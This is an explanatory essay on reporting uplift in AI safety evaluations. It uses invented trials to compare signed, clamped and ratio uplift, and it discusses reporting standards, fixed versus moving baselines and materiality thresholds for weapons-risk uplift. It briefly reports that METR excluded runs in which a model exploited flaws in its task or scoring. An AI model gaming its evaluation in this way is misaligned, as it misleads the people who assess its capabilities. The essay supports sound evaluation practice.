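Readers can correct for a faulty baseline only if the report includes enough information about it. Evaluators can publish each arm's score with its sample size and interval, describe who or what produced the baseline, and include the signed uplift, which readers can recalculate from the scores.

### One trial reported in four ways

In an invented trial, 100 novices have a chatbot and another 100 have only the internet. Everyone attempts three tasks: planning an experiment, finding the fault in a failed one, and doing a long calculation. The table gives the results as raw scores and as three kinds of uplift figure, with 95% intervals in brackets.

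| Task | With the chatbot | Internet only | Clamped uplift | Signed uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 45% (36 to 55) | 30% (22 to 40) | 15 points | +15 points (+2 to +28) | 1.5 |
| Fault-finding | 24% (17 to 33) | 30% (22 to 40) | 0 points | −6 points (−18 to +6) | 0.8 |
| Calculation | 12% (7 to 20) | 3% (1 to 8) | 9 points | +9 points (+2 to +16) | 4.0 |
| Average | 27% | 21% | 8 points | +6 points | 2.1 |

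A month later, the evaluator discovers that the person marking the internet group's fault-finding answers used an old answer key and passed 12 wrong answers. The baseline for that task should have been 18%, not 30%.

Anyone with the raw scores can redo the subtraction. The uplift on fault-finding becomes 24 − 18, or +6 points, and the average uplift rises from 6 to 10. They can also use the sample sizes to calculate the new interval for fault-finding, −5 to +17.

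A reader who has only the signed uplift can add 12 points to −6 and get the same +6, but only if the evaluator announces the size of the error. If the evaluator announces only the corrected baseline of 18%, the reader can't correct the uplift, because −6 doesn't show what the old baseline was.

The ratio has the opposite problem. To correct a ratio of 0.8, the reader must divide it by 18/30, the new baseline as a share of the old one. Knowing only that the baseline was 12 points too high isn't enough, because 0.8 could come from a score of 24% against a baseline of 30%, which corrects to 1.33, or from 48% against 60%, which corrects to 1.0.

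The clamped zero could stand for a loss of any size, so the reader knows only that the corrected uplift is at most 12 points. Adding 12 to the zero would give 12 points for both the task and the average, when the correct figures are 6 and 10.

Averaging the ratios gives 2.1, which suggests that the chatbot doubles people's success. The average is that high mostly because 12 people in the chatbot group managed the calculation, compared with three in the internet group. Dividing the chatbot group's average score by the internet group's gives 27/21, or 1.3. A reader needs the raw scores to notice that the two methods disagree.

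The signed uplift still needs its own interval, because comparing the two arms' intervals by eye can mislead. On the planning task, the arms' intervals overlap between 36% and 40%, but the interval for the uplift excludes zero.

If both arms answer the same questions, as is usual in tests of AI agents, even the two scores and the sample size are not enough to calculate that interval. In the running example, the model scored 62% with the search tool and 48% without it on 100 questions. With the tool, it might have fixed 14 wrong answers and lost no right ones, or fixed 52 and lost 38. The standard error of the uplift is 3.5 points in the first case and 9.4 in the second. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for each question in both arms, or at least the numbers of answers fixed and lost.

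### What reporting standards require

AI companies usually publish safety test results in a model report, also called a system card, when they release a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for how these reports should present chemical and biological benchmarks. On each criterion, a report gets one point, half a point or nothing. For full marks, it must give the model's score with an interval and the number of runs. If it has a human baseline, it must also give:

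- the people's score and its interval
- their number, their qualifications and how the evaluator recruited them
- the time, resources and incentives they had
- any important differences between their test and the model's.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that readers can't judge risk from a score of 60% alone. A company without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.

The model report itself has to include the baseline, even if the paper that introduced the benchmark already contains one, because companies modify benchmarks. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, a biology test, into open-ended ones. Subtracting a human score on the original version from o3's score would compare two different tests.

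One of the standard's invented examples shows why it helps to print scores, conditions and differences together. A model scores 47.3% in the ordinary set-up and 63.7% with better software around it and more computing resources, a difference of 16.4 points. The table also shows that the first score is the mean of five runs, while the second is the best of five. Choosing the best run would raise the score even if the software and resources made no difference, so the 16.4 points do not isolate their effect.

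Raw scores can also reveal unexpected losses. Companies sometimes test a version of a model without its safeguards to find out what it could do if someone bypassed them. In two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the training used to stop a model refusing requests may make it less capable. Reporting the negative uplift from removing the safeguards as zero would have hidden the loss.

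The criteria cover only the reporting, so a report that accurately describes a poor baseline could still get full marks. Even so, Gupta and colleagues say that no model report met the standard. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that model reports often leave out whether people in an uplift study had a day or a week for the task.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines for trials with people. Under these guidelines, researchers should report each group's average, standard deviation and size, so that others can combine the results with those of later trials. They should also give the effect in its original units with a 95% interval, and explain their choice of control group. The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. The invented trial's planning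 result has a p-value of about 0.03, so it would not meet that level.

The guidelines also include a template for stating a result. The fault-finding result, before the correction, might be written as: "Among novices, access to the chatbot changed the success rate by −6 points (95% interval −18 to +6), compared with internet search, over one day." Writers who follow the template have to name the baseline and keep the sign. The authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

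Another guideline is to record how much each group actually used AI. The main analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Researchers can then estimate the effect of use by dividing the measured uplift by the difference between the two groups' rates of use. In the earlier example, 30% of the control group secretly used AI and the measured uplift was 14 points. If everyone in the AI group used it, dividing 14 by 0.7 recovers the full 20 points. This estimate is the effect on people who used AI only because the trial gave them access, and it assumes that being in the AI group affected results only through AI use. Readers can check the calculation only if the report gives both rates.

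OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators report the claim they are testing, the tasks, the exact system and harness, the budget, how they drew out the model's best performance, and how they checked for invalid results. These details can change a score a great deal. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting runs in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. In a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved its performance by up to 59%.

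The list has no item for what people achieve without the model, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still leave readers unable to calculate an uplift over internet search. This matters less for a test of safeguards than for a claim that a model helps novices. OpenAI does ask evaluators to run a "baseline" through Codex, its coding agent, but there the word means a minimum standard for the harness, not a comparison without AI.

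The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want researchers to state which earlier tool or way of working the AI replaces. They also suggest standard control conditions for common settings, such as academic research and professional services, which would make studies easier to compare. Someone would have to decide how often to update these conditions, because ordinary office software now often includes AI.

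### Fixed and moving baselines in safety thresholds

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that commit them to extra precautions if a model reaches a certain level of danger. For weapons, that level often depends on uplift. According to Gupta and colleagues, these frameworks mostly call for studies that show whether a model gives non-experts expert-level instruction, reliable help and a material uplift. Companies differ considerably in how they measure this.

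The wording of the baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Gupta and colleagues define uplift as the improvement over "other publicly available research or tools", and they gave their control group an ordinary search engine. But a free AI model is also a publicly available tool, so the same definition could justify a much higher baseline. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoided this ambiguity with its fixed 2021 baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out a similar ambiguity in many thresholds based on expert ability, which don't specify whether the experts have access to AI.

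Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 20% of the time with the tools available in a fixed past year. A company releases four models, and its rivals match each one before it releases the next.

| Release | Success with the new model | Success with the best alternative | Uplift over the fixed baseline | Uplift over the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27% | 20% | +7 points | +7 points |
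| Second | 33% | 27% | +13 points | +6 points |
| Third | 40% | 33% | +20 points | +7 points |
| Fourth | 45% | 40% | +25 points | +5 points |

With a threshold of 15 points, the third release triggers precautions under the fixed baseline, but no release does under the moving one. This is the "boiling frog" problem, which McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting".

The best argument for the moving baseline is that it matches the decision the company faces. If the company withheld its fourth model, people could use a rival's and succeed 40% of the time, so withholding it would prevent only 5 of the 25 points. Paskov and colleagues also warn that an outdated baseline can make comparisons unrealistic.

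However, this argument can excuse every company at once. If two companies release equally capable models that raise novices' success rate to 45%, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing beyond the other's, even though novices now succeed 25 percentage points more often than before. The fixed baseline is therefore better for deciding what rules should apply to all companies and what defences a country needs, while the moving baseline is better for estimating the effect of one release, provided that the alternatives are actually available to the people of concern.

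Researchers who publish raw scores don't have to choose a single baseline. If they report all three success rates from a trial of the fourth model (20%, 40% and 45%), readers can calculate the uplift over each baseline.

A threshold can also use the raw score alone. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a panel of biosecurity experts agrees that a benchmark score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything above 65% is highly concerning. This threshold is vulnerable to errors in the experts' judgement but not to errors in a measured baseline. An uplift threshold, like a threshold for the ratio, can be impossible to reach when the baseline is high. In one of the standard's examples, a novice uplift of at least 30 points is one of the signs of elevated risk, but no model could produce that uplift if novices already succeed more than 70% of the time.

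### The threshold exceedance proposal

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues proposed rules for deciding whether an uplift is material. In their study of weapons planning, experts graded written plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The uplift counts as material if, on at least one of the grading scales, the difference meets two conditions:

1. It is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction that makes the test stricter when there are more comparisons.
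2. It is at least 10% of the scale's range, which means 10 points on a scale from 0% to 100%.

Both conditions must hold for people who write a plan from scratch with AI and for people who use AI to revise a plan they wrote without it. Revision has no control group, so the extra day of work could inflate its measured uplift. Requiring both groups to meet the conditions reduces this problem, because the extra day can't inflate the uplift from writing a plan from scratch.

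In at least one weapon category, AI made one kind of planning better and the other worse, and both differences were statistically significant.

The rules prevent false alarms well but can easily miss a real uplift. If the true uplift is exactly 10 points in both comparisons, each estimate has about an even chance of falling below 10 points. The comparisons share some first-day plans, so their errors tend to go in the same direction, and the chance that both estimates reach 10 points on any one scale is between a quarter and a half.

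Testing many scales makes significance even harder to reach. Suppose plan scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and an evaluator compares 46 people who had AI with 90 who did not. The standard error is 3.6 points. If the evaluator corrects for 20 tests, the measured uplift must be about 11 points to be significant, and the comparison would detect a true uplift of 10 points only about 40% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a confidence interval whose upper end is below 10 points.

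The study also shows why raw scores need a baseline. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69% of cases in one weapon category and 68% in another, but the study confirmed a material uplift only in the second. Someone who saw only the percentages would probably think the risks were about equal.

For most of its grading scales, the main text of the paper gives the differences between the groups and whether they crossed the thresholds, but not each group's average score. A reader who suspects that the control group did unusually badly therefore can't check this or substitute a control group from another study. The company later added safeguards and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. That could mean that uplift fell from 10.1 to 9.9 points, or that it fell to zero.

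### Choosing the headline figure

An error in the baseline distorts the uplift but not the raw score of the group with AI. If an evaluator finds that the control group was tired or secretly used AI, researchers can later compare that raw score with a better baseline, as long as they recruit similar people and use the same tasks.

But a raw score doesn't show how much the AI added, which is usually what a buyer or a safety team wants to know. The 15-point uplift on the invented trial's planning task does show this, though it is only as accurate as the 30% baseline.

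Publishing more figures also makes it easier for people to choose the comparison that suits them. A vendor can quote the uplift over the weakest baseline, while a critic can quote the uplift over the strongest. Evaluators can limit this by naming the main comparison before the trial starts and reporting its signed uplift as the headline result, in the same table as both arms' scores.

Another objection is that publishing details of weapons tests could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues allow companies to leave sensitive details out of the public report if they give those details to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it received them. The average scores of two groups seldom reveal how to do anything dangerous, so this risk is a better reason to withhold the tasks than the scores.

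The direction of an error matters for safety decisions. Clamping negative results to zero tends to overstate the average danger, while secret AI use in the control group tends to understate it, so a report with both problems can give the right figure by accident.

Suppose the true uplifts in the invented trial were +15, −6 and +9 points, an average of 6. If a quarter of the internet group secretly used the chatbot and benefited from it as much as the chatbot group, the measured uplifts would shrink to +11.25, −4.5 and +6.75. Clamping the loss to zero would bring their average back to 6. A reader who then learned about the secret use and corrected for it by dividing by 0.75 would get 8, which is 2 points too high. With both groups' scores on each task, the reader could calculate the unclamped average of 4.5, and the same correction would give 6.
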